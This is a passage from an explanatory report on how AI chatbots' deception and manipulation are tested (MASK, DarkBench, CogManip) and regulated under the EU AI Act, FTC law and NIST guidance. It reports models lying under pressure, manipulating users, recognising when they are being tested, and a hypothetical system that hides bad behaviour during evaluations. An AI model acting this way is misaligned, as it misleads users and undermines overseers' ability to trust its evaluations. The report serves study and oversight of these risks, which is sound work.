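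These correlations don't show that guilt puts people off, because a model may turn to guilt only after someone has resisted its other arguments. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

A developer therefore can't assume that a model has little influence because it rarely uses these techniques. And if trying to manipulate people is itself wrong, a weak effect doesn't excuse a model that often tries. Asking users wouldn't reveal the problem either. In the policy studies, people rated the model told to manipulate 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, and the other version 4.25.

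Results from India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to act on health and public policy, for example by signing a petition or giving up money, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons combine all three conditions, including the cards, so they show that people in India responded differently to the study, but not necessarily that AI manipulation works differently there. Still, it would be unwise to assume that results from testing a model on Americans apply in India.

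### Separating lies from ignorance

If a pharmacy's chatbot wrongly says that an allergy tablet doesn't cause drowsiness, a test that checks only accuracy can't show whether it lied or made an honest mistake. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and is intended to make someone accept it as true. By "belief" they mean an answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise.

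| What the model holds true | What it tells the customer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet causes drowsiness | It causes drowsiness | Honest and accurate |
| The tablet causes drowsiness | It doesn't | A lie |
| The tablet doesn't cause drowsiness | It doesn't | Honest but mistaken |
| The tablet doesn't cause drowsiness | It causes drowsiness | A lie that happens to be true |

The test first establishes what the model believes. Scale AI's *MASK*, a public ranking of models on the benchmark, gives the example question of whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. Researchers ask the question neutrally three times. If the answers agree, the researchers ask two related questions. If those answers are also consistent, they count the model as having a belief.

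Testers then put the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful. It might have to write a press statement for a company with something to hide, or continue a draft that already contains a falsehood. Some instructions privately give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user something else. A second AI model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the model's belief.

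Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 percent, with most of the other well-known models in between. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 84 percent of cases, which suggests that the test detects more than accidental errors.

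Newer models do much better. Anthropic published its report on testing Claude Mythos Preview, the *System Card* (2026), alongside the model in April. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that report, the model scored 95.4 percent for honesty on MASK, compared with 90.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a separate test, Mythos Preview rejected false premises in users' questions 80 percent of the time.

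A model's MASK score is the percentage of cases in which it doesn't lie, so it includes evasive answers and cases where the model had no stable belief. Scale AI reports that these make up about 25 to 35 percent of responses. A model that lied in 5 cases out of 100, dodged the question in 30 and was honest in 65 would score 95, the same as a model that lied in 5 and was honest in 95. Evasive answers can still leave people without a warning, as when a van driver asks about drowsiness and gets a vague reply.

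Ren and colleagues also left out lies of omission, such as praising a fund's returns without mentioning its risks. The Bullshit Index from the simulated shop has a similar gap because it, too, compares a model's explicit claims with what the model rates as true.

### Tests for manipulative design

A "dark pattern" is a design feature that steers people against their own intentions. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in chatbots. They wrote 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour, gave them to 14 models and had three of those models judge all the answers.

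| Behaviour | What the judges looked for | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Trying to befriend the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
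| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The average was 48 percent, with individual models ranging from 30 to 61 percent. The researchers designed the prompts to bring out bad behaviour, so the average doesn't estimate how often chatbots manipulate people in everyday use. It also combines manipulation with other problems, such as writing a false news story on request, which may do harm but doesn't manipulate the person who asked. The models were from the GPT-4o and Claude 3 generation, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

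Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test the private instructions that companies add to their products. They also say that chatbots selling subscriptions might use "confirmshaming", making people feel bad about declining an offer, which DarkBench doesn't test for. A gym's chatbot could therefore do well on DarkBench even if it made members feel guilty about leaving.

*DarkPatterns-LLM* is smaller, with 401 examples, each pairing a safe answer with an unsafe one. Both use fixed examples, but the gym's guilt trip depended on something the woman had said earlier.

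Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whole conversations in *CogManip*. They created 1,000 situations, such as a cautious person near retirement deciding where to put a pension, and had 13 models advise a simulated user over four turns. A judge rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, for a maximum total of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30.

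Those four are among the more capable models in the group, but so is GPT-5.4, which scored lower. More capable models are therefore not necessarily more manipulative. The judge never found a model flatly denying a fact or insisting on a falsehood. It did find flattery, vagueness and attempts to reframe the user's problem, which simple safety rules are less likely to catch.

Instructions greatly changed how DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved in tests by Yue and colleagues. When they told it to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first, its score for encouraging dependency fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. Both scores rose when they told it to push for a particular outcome, such as keeping the user talking. The same changes had little effect on how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4. A developer who tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with neutral instructions would therefore learn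 little about how it behaves when a business, such as a gym, tells it to keep members.

*AI Watchdog* (August 2026) describes a way to test such tactics on real people. The researchers script the manipulation and let an AI write the rest of the conversation around it. Each task has five manipulative turns, each followed by a choice, such as whether to accept the AI's suggestion. Other choices follow neutral turns so that participants don't learn to expect a trick. Participants can also flag any message that seems manipulative. Because every participant sees the same tactics at the same points, researchers can measure the effect of each one. The method doesn't measure how often a model would use these tactics.

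### No standard test for fabricated authority

No standard test covers fabricated authority, though some benchmarks each cover a small part of it. DarkBench tests for chatbots that pose as people, and MASK tests for made-up statistics. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes tests of whether Claude invents the contents of a file it was never given, which is similar to citing a study that doesn't exist. The DeepMind trials counted eight techniques, but claiming a false credential was not one of them, so a model's false claim to be a doctor would not have been counted.

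CogManip comes closest to testing for fabricated authority, because "authority faking" is one of its 15 strategies. The strategy was rare, averaging less than 1 point out of 10, but each extra point was associated with a drop of about 0.13 in the simulated user's resistance score, which runs from 0 to 1. No other strategy had a steeper drop. The figure comes from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of situation, and the users were simulated, so it is only a reason to run the same test with people.

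Fabricated authority should be easier to test for than most manipulation, because testers can check a licence number against the public register, while judges can disagree about whether a remark is an appeal to guilt. A developer could set up a thousand characters who work as doctors, lawyers or therapists, have testers ask each one whether it is real and what its licence number is, and count the false claims. It could also ask the model for references on a thousand subjects and look them up. Spotlight PA did part of this on a small scale with companion apps.

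A test for fabricated authority would need to report invented sources, credentials and identities separately, because the remedies differ. A search tool might remove most of the invented references without stopping a chatbot character from claiming to be a psychiatrist. The test should also cover citations of real sources that don't support the claim.

### How far to trust the results

The tests differ in who plays the user and who does the judging.

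| Test | Who plays the user | Length | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind trials | Paid participants | At least five exchanges | AI counts techniques; participants report beliefs and make choices |
| MASK | Prewritten prompts | Mostly a single answer | AI extracts claims; a program compares them |
| DarkBench | Prewritten prompts | A single answer | Three AI models, with human review |
| CogManip | GPT-4o | Four turns | GPT-4o, with human ratings for a sample |

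#### AI judges

Nobody can read every answer in tests of this size, so researchers use AI judges and check a sample by hand. The judge in the DeepMind trials was 95 percent accurate on clear examples. On a harder set of answers that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57 percent of the time.

The human raters may not be a reliable standard either. On a small number of the hard cases, experts agreed slightly more with the AI judge (0.15) than with ordinary raters (−0.05), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People evidently don't share a clear idea of what counts as an appeal to fear or a false promise. The gap between 30.3 and 8.8 percent is large enough to be meaningful even with many misjudgements, but a fall from 8.8 to 8 percent would mean little.

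AI judges may also be biased towards models from their own developer. In DarkBench, the Gemini judge was more lenient than the Claude and GPT judges about brand bias in Gemini models. Using several judges helps, though they could all miss the same problem.

Companies rely more on automated testing as the number of tests grows. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, including deception. This kind of assessment can cover far more situations than human testers could, but it will miss any type of deception that its automated judge doesn't recognise.

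#### Simulated users and short conversations

Software can simulate thousands of users cheaply and without hurting anyone, but simulated users may not behave like real people. Akbulut and colleagues also ran policy conversations with simulated users. They found manipulative techniques in 64.5 percent of the model's responses when they told it to manipulate, and in 22.3 percent when they gave it only a hidden goal. Both figures are more than twice those with real people. The researchers think the simulated users behaved differently from real ones. They could also give the model more aggressive instructions because no one could be hurt, which may explain some of the gap.

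Short tests can mislead too. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) recorded models' positions on 90 questions and then challenged them with philosophical arguments, such as the claim that nobody can know anything. Nemotron 3 Super gave way least often after one challenge, in 23 percent of cases. But when they kept arguing in a longer test, Nemotron's answers got worse in 32 percent of cases and recovered in 12 percent. Mistral Small gave way more often at first but recovered in 51 percent. A developer that tested only one challenge would have chosen the wrong model for long conversations.

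Even the longer tests last only a few turns, while someone may talk to a companion chatbot every evening for a year. Longer contact doesn't always mean more influence. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely changed people's political views. But that experiment was about politics, so it can't show how months of flattery affect a lonely person.

#### The limit on causing harm

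Researchers can't ethically test a chatbot by having it talk someone out of taking heart medicine. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used invented supplements and a bonus of a few pounds. They also barred participants from leaving the browser window to look anything up. Outside the trials, people may take more care with their own money, and they can ask a friend or read a review first. But someone who is ill or in debt may be easier to frighten than a paid participant, so the trials could overstate or understate the real-world danger.

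Rare harms are also easy to miss. About 6,800 of the participants talked to the AI. If a model seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of that size would have a roughly even chance of including no cases, but about a hundred people would be harmed among a million users. Testing more people would help only if they resembled the people at risk. A trial that excludes anyone in a mental health crisis, as an ethics board might well require, can't measure how the model affects them.

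#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it realizes it is being tested. Ren and colleagues avoided names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company" in MASK because a model could take them as a sign that nobody would use its answer. According to *Section 4a* of the summary of Anthropic's report, the company's automated audit of Claude Mythos Preview ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. In about 29 percent of the transcripts, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

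Evidence that a model suspected it was being tested doesn't show that it behaved better as a result. It could also behave worse, if it treated the scenario as a game in which lying was part of its role. To measure the effect, researchers have to compare how the model acts when it suspects a test with how it acts when it doesn't. Anthropic (2026) lists this awareness as a subject of investigation in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. More realistic scenarios should help, but a more capable model may notice smaller clues.

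#### Harms that come later

Some informational harms can't appear in any test before release, however realistic, because they need time or large numbers of users to develop. Examples are a loss of trust in real doctors and the closure of newspapers that lose readers to AI summaries. A test participant who has used a chatbot for only half an hour also hasn't had time to form the habit of not checking its answers.

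Before release, developers can test for some of the causes of these harms, such as flattery, false credentials and missing warnings. To find the effects, they have to follow users after release and compare them with people who use the product less or not at all. A developer could release a model to a small group first and watch for problems before expanding, but this would miss damage that occurs only when most of a society uses the same few systems.

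## What laws and official frameworks require before deployment

A pharmacy whose chatbot poses as a doctor may break a law against misleading people as soon as the chatbot makes the claim, and another law only if the claim is also likely to hurt someone. Before release, a regulator can act under the first law on what the chatbot writes in a test, but applying the second also requires someone to predict what customers will do after reading it.

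| Rule | What it takes to break it, or to sue |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulation or deception that causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Not telling people that they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated material |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A misleading or aggressive practice that is likely to change a consumer's decision |
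| US Federal Trade Commission Act | A claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices |
| A damages claim in a US federal court | Concrete harm to the person suing |

Licensing laws, such as the one Pennsylvania is using against Character.AI, also apply to the conduct alone.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in certain harmful ways. The European Commission published its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* two days later. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines are non-binding and each case needs its own assessment.

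The ban applies only when all its conditions are met, so it may not cover a deceptive chatbot that does little harm. For example, a pharmacy in Dublin might have its chatbot pose as a doctor and invent a midnight deadline, leading a van driver to pay €3 extra for a newer allergy tablet that suits him well.

| Condition | The Dublin pharmacy |
|---|---|
| A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Met |
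| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Met by the false doctor and the false deadline |
| The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Probably met |
| The changed behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Not met by a loss of €3 |

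Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, such as an image that flashes by too fast to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine a person's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses, and they count even if the person notices them but can't resist. A gym chatbot that guilt-trips a woman trying to cancel her membership could therefore qualify, even though she sees what it is doing.

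The European Commission takes "appreciably" to mean that the technique substantially reduces someone's ability to decide for themselves. Regulators normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. If the manipulation is tailored to one person, they can ask how it affects that person instead.

#### How much harm is significant

The Act doesn't define "significant harm". The European Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The main types of harm it recognises are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't count as significant, but a serious effect on someone's health does. A false belief can lead to any of these types of harm but is not itself one of them.

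A regulator could act before any harm has happened, for example against a chatbot that is likely to talk drivers into taking a sedating tablet before a shift. Small losses are hard to add together under this test, because the Commission says that the effects on each individual should always be "material and significant", although the number of people affected also matters. Even if a million customers each overpaid by €3, the pharmacy might not break the ban.

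Whether the Commission considers an AI system prohibited depends heavily on harm. In one of its examples, a well-being chatbot meant to help people live healthily exploits their weaknesses and pushes some of them into dangerous habits, such as excessive sport without rest or water. A user could have a heart attack. The Commission considers this chatbot prohibited even if its provider never intended the behaviour, because the provider didn't take suitable precautions against it.

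In the second, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. They may feel some discomfort and stress, but the Commission considers this temporary and outweighed by the health benefit, so the ban does not apply.

The smoking example is hard to reconcile with the law's purpose. The Commission says the ban protects autonomy and human dignity, and a subliminal message bypasses a smoker's reasoning even if it improves his health. Susser and colleagues would say the message harmed him, though the benefit might outweigh the harm. Under Article 5, the harm to his autonomy doesn't count by itself.

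A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly. Without the threshold, a shop could face such a fine over a slightly misleading banner.

#### Whether anyone has to intend it

Lawyers disagree about the role of intent in the European Commission's guidelines. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a purposefully manipulative technique is prohibited only if the provider or deployer intends to cause significant harm. DLA Piper (2025), writing about the draft guidelines, concluded that no human has to intend any deception.

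The guidelines support DLA Piper's reading. The European Commission says the ban does not require the provider, the deployer or the system to intend harm, and covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A model might learn to manipulate people from its training data, or because human raters reward manipulation. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on ratings from simulated users.

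The word "purposefully" probably causes some of the confusion. It describes a technique that aims to control behaviour, whether or not the company wants to harm its customers. A manager who tells a chatbot to frighten customers into buying has chosen a manipulative technique even if he believes the product is good for them.

The Commission doesn't count "merely incidental" manipulation as purposeful if the provider has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. A developer that never tested for manipulation would struggle to use this exception. The Commission also expects developers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards before release and to tell companies deploying the chatbots which uses are forbidden.

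A system that incidentally hallucinates facts may likewise not count as deceptive, particularly if its provider has warned users and added safeguards. But the Commission applies this only if the system is kept out of sensitive areas such as health, education and elections, so a pharmacy would have a weaker defence than a film recommendation website.

One of the Commission's examples of deception is a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends and then resumes it. The ban may cover such a system if significant harm is reasonably likely.

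#### Two laws that fill some of the gaps

Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires significant harm, but the system doesn't have to impair an informed decision, because the law assumes that these people are already less able to protect themselves. The European Commission says that loneliness is not a vulnerability of this kind, since anyone can be lonely. A companion app that exploits an adult's loneliness would therefore be prohibited only if it met the conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

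Consumer law covers the Dublin driver much better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm. A regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to make an average consumer make a purchasing decision he wouldn't otherwise have made. Even accurate information can break the directive if its presentation misleads people. The directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair includes falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon in order to force a quick decision, so the midnight deadline is illegal even if the newer tablets save the driver's life.

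The directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it wouldn't help a voter misled by a campaign's chatbot. The AI Act, by contrast, protects people in any setting if the harm is serious enough.

### What the Code of Practice asks developers to do

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whose failures could spread across the whole EU. These developers must assess and reduce what the Act calls "systemic risks". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can show that it is doing this. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties also apply to developers that don't sign.

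"Harmful manipulation" is one of four risks that every signatory has to assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and cyberattacks. Samwald and colleagues use the term for the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual. The target can be a large part of the population or a few people who make very important decisions. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

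Unlike Article 5, this definition covers distorted beliefs as well as behaviour. A model that could convince millions of voters of a false story might qualify before anyone had lost money or fallen ill. But the definition leaves out most small-scale manipulation, such as a fake doctor selling tablets to van drivers.

The code describes a process that the developer has to complete before release. The examples here are invented.

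| Step | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Puts harmful manipulation on its list of risks, along with any others it finds | The model is unusually good at befriending people |
| Build scenarios | Describes how the harm could come about | A campaign uses thousands of fake companions to influence voters |
| Evaluate | Tests what the model can do, what it tends to do and what effect it has | A randomised trial measures how far the model changes people's votes in a mock election |
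| Estimate | Judges how probable and how severe the harm is | "Unlikely, but high impact" |
| Decide | Compares the risk with tiers it has defined in advance, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable | The company delays release until a filter blocks the campaign's instructions |
| Report | Sends the EU's AI Office a justification of its decision | The report includes the results of the trial |

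The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because a test might miss part of what a model can do. The developer's report must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

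Samwald and colleagues require tiers based on a model's capabilities, which may also reflect how it tends to behave. Setting a tier for manipulation is difficult because the results in Google DeepMind's trials depended heavily on the subject and the country. A developer could choose a favourable subject and stay below its own limit. The requirements for state-of-the-art tests and independent evaluators should make this harder, but they don't specify which subject to test.

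The code gives ordinary falsehood a minor place. Samwald and colleagues list a tendency to hallucinate, produce misinformation or obscure sources as a possible cause of systemic risk, but not as a specified risk. They also mention false content and risks to public mental health among the examples developers should consider when looking for other risks. A developer could treat either as systemic, but has more freedom to decide that it isn't than with a specified risk.

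*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office met signatories of the code in July 2026 and told them that studying how people use a released model can form part of the monitoring the code requires. They also discussed clauses that would let a developer release a riskier model because a competitor had already done so. The Office said that developers could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence. This restriction matters for manipulation because each new persuasive chatbot may add little to what people can already get elsewhere, but all of them together could have a large effect.

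### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure, and a company can violate it without harming anyone. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 or later but, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), left most of Article 50 on schedule. By early December 2026, all but one of Article 50's requirements applied.

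| Requirement | Who has to meet it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious | Developers | 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or sorting by biometric data | Companies that deploy it | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Companies that deploy it | 2 August 2026 |
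| Put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Developers | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Make tools for detecting watermarks work with one another | Developers | 2 February 2027 |

Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes the official guidelines on the EU's transparency duties. Under them, a company can't hide the disclosure in its terms and conditions or rely on a vague word such as "assist". People's general awareness that AI exists doesn't make it obvious that a particular chat partner is a machine. The standard is stricter if children or elderly people are likely to use the product.

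AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone, also have to disclose whom they are acting for. This could expose some hidden aims. For example, a customer who learns that a health adviser works for a gym has a reason to ask what the adviser has left out.

Deepfakes need a label whether or not anyone intends to deceive. A realistic video of a politician needs one even if its maker meant it as a harmless demonstration, although creative works can use a less intrusive label. AI-written text on a matter of public interest needs a label unless a competent person has properly reviewed it, not just quickly checked the spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

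The requirement to label public-interest text doesn't cover a chatbot's reply that only the user can see. The chatbot has to say that it is AI, but Article 50 doesn't require its answer to be true or complete. A chatbot could comply with Article 50 and still wrongly tell a driver that a tablet won't make them sleepy, which could lead to a serious crash.

According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026), the obligations aim to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. Disclosure should help with impersonation, because someone who knows that a companion is software won't travel to New York to meet it. It will probably help less with flattery, which still worked in Cheng and colleagues' experiments when people knew its source. Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever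 is higher.

### NIST's voluntary framework

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. Many organisations instead use voluntary guidance from NIST, the government's standards agency, which published a general framework for managing AI risks in 2023 and a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024.

The profile lists twelve risks. One is "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination, such as a pharmacy chatbot inventing a side effect. Another is "information integrity", which concerns the wider exchange of information, including material that blurs fact and opinion or that someone could use in a disinformation campaign, such as ten thousand fake articles about a vaccine.

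Separating fabrication from propaganda makes sense because they need different precautions. A developer can reduce invented drug side effects by checking answers against a medical database, but propaganda can mislead even when its facts are accurate. The profile has no separate entry for manipulation, though some of it falls under "human-AI configuration", which covers over-reliance on AI and emotional entanglement with it.

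NIST's profile suggests just over 200 actions. One that applies directly to fabricated authority is to check the sources and citations in a system's output, before release and during later monitoring. This advice holds whether or not a false citation has harmed anyone, but NIST can't penalise a developer that ignores it.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general framework, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). A notice on the framework says a revision is in progress. The instruction, as the notice describes it, doesn't mention NIST's profile for generative AI.

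Removing the word would probably matter less for confabulation than for information integrity. A company already has reasons to stop a chatbot inventing side effects, regardless of the term NIST uses. It has less reason to worry about how its product affects public debate, so official advice may make more difference there.

### Deception law in the United States

US law already forbids deceptive business practices, whether or not they involve AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test in a 1983 policy statement. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do about the product. The FTC judges whether it is misleading from the point of view of a consumer acting reasonably, or of a reasonable member of the group that a company targets, such as people who are ill.

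The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone fell for it, and it doesn't need separate proof of injury. In the policy statement, it reasons that people who would have chosen differently without the deception have been injured, so a material claim is likely to cause injury. On this view, the van driver's changed choice is the harm, even if he likes his new tablets.

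DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal work. The final order, in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It also barred the company from claiming without evidence that the service performs like a real lawyer.

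The FTC acted against DoNotPay over what the company told people about its product, not what the software wrote for them, so it didn't have to find a customer who had lost in court because of a bad document. A company therefore has to test a "robot lawyer" before advertising it as one, though the FTC has less to object to if the company promises nothing about accuracy. If a pharmacy's chatbot claims to be a doctor, that should count as a claim by the pharmacy, just as it would if a shop assistant told the same lie.

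The FTC has been less consistent about tools that might help others deceive. In 2024 it ordered Rytr, a writing service, to stop offering a feature that produced detailed customer reviews from very little information. In December 2025 it set that order aside, citing the AI Action Plan. Who runs the agency can therefore affect whether it acts against a tool solely because the tool could be used to deceive.

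#### Eight states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have begun to sue over chatbots under their states' consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence.

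OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of both hurting children and deceiving adults. The first claim depends on what happened to users. The second could succeed if OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT was, much as DoNotPay misled them about its legal skill. This may be easier to prove, because the states can compare the company's public statements with its internal test results and don't have to show why a particular teenager came to harm.

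The eight states suing OpenAI are using a legal method that has been used before. Their suits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. But social media companies mostly distribute what other people post, while ChatGPT writes its own answers, so OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the dangerous advice came from someone else.

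#### When a misled person can sue

Private individuals face a further obstacle in US federal courts, which hear a claim only if the person suing has suffered a concrete harm. The leading case on false information is the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*.

A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a TransUnion credit report had flagged his name as a possible match with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with misleading alerts in their files.

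TransUnion had sent businesses the reports of 1,853 people in the class, and the Court held that they had suffered a concrete harm similar to defamation. The other 6,332 had equally misleading alerts, but TransUnion had not shown them to any business in the period covered by the case. In an opinion by Justice Kavanaugh, the Court ruled five to four that these people lacked standing to claim damages because they had not suffered a concrete harm.

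The story that ChatGPT made up about a Norwegian man murdering his children raises the same problem. The story is equally false whoever has seen it, but if only he has, his position under this rule resembles that of the 6,332, although he might be able to claim for distress. If his employer has seen it, he is more like the 1,853.

A similar test applies to people who complain that they didn't get information they were entitled to. In *TransUnion*, the Court rejected claims that the company had sent people their files in the wrong format, because nobody apart from Ramirez had shown that the format harmed them. A customer whose chatbot never mentioned drowsiness would probably need to show that the omission caused harm. Losing even a few dollars can be enough, but proving that the chatbot caused the loss may cost much more.

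The rule applies to federal courts, and state courts can set their own. A state attorney general can also still enforce the state's consumer law in its courts. Public authorities in the United States can therefore often act against deception even when the victims can't sue.

### How impact assessments score harm

An impact assessment is a structured attempt, preferably made before anyone uses a system, to predict how it will affect people. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, guides companies in doing this for AI. Companies following it describe the system, its intended uses and its foreseeable misuses, then list the people it could affect and record the likely benefits and harms. Each company sets its own scales for rating impacts and its own thresholds for further review.

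HUDERIA is a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024. Assessors consider how grave a possible harm is (its "scale"), how many people it would affect (its "scope"), whether it could be reversed and how likely it is. They also consult people whom the system may affect and plan how to reduce the risks. HUDERIA is also guidance, so no country has to use it.

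These criteria work well for a crash, but less well for harm to people's ability to judge what is true. The ratings below are only illustrative.

| Possible harm | Gravity | People affected | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing warning leads a driver to crash | Very high | Few | No |
| A fake doctor sells dearer tablets | Low | Many | The money is, but the misplaced trust may last |
| Months of flattery make people worse at settling quarrels | Unknown | Possibly many | Unknown |
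| People stop believing real doctors online | Hard to state for any one person | Potentially everyone | Slowly, if at all |

Suppose a company rates gravity from 1 to 5 and multiplies it by the number of people affected. One fatal crash scores 5, and a million overpayments of €3 score a million. The overpayments would then count 200,000 times as much as a death, which is absurd. If the company looks only at gravity, the overpayments score 1 and drop off its list. Under either method, the company still has to decide for itself how many small deceptions matter as much as one serious injury.

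Reversibility is also hard to rate. Costello and colleagues reversed the belief in conspiracy theories that their AI had encouraged, so false beliefs can be quite reversible. But this works only if someone finds out who has been misled and tells them, because a misled person, unlike someone with a broken leg, may not know that anything is wrong.

The loss of trust in real doctors is the hardest harm to assess. No single chatbot would cause it, so a hundred companies could each honestly rate their own product's contribution as negligible. HUDERIA does tell assessors to consider democracy and society as well as individual users. But a pharmacy has little chance of estimating its effect on a nation's trust in medicine, so a rating of "moderate" would be a guess.

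These assessments can improve a product even when their scores are inaccurate. A pharmacy that has to write down who its chatbot might mislead, and how, is more likely to notice that van drivers use it before work.

### The free-speech objection

Rules against misleading speech give officials some power to decide what is misleading. The AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation to help protect free speech. Critics of EU rules also worry about the effect on speech. A developer facing a fine of 7 percent of its turnover, for example, might make its chatbot refuse to discuss a disputed treatment, even with a patient who needs to know the arguments on both sides.

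The US Constitution protects some lies. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed in public to have received the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a law that made such claims a crime. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck the law down. Under the leading opinion, falsehood alone doesn't put speech outside the First Amendment, but the government can restrict lies told to commit fraud or to gain money or other valuable benefits.

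A rule against all fabricated authority is harder to defend than one against fake doctors who sell tablets. A pharmacy that uses a fake doctor is lying to get money, and misleading advertising has no First Amendment protection. A character in an interactive novel may claim a medical degree only because the story needs a doctor. Companion apps such as Character.AI's fall in between, because the character sells nothing directly but the company profits from the conversation.

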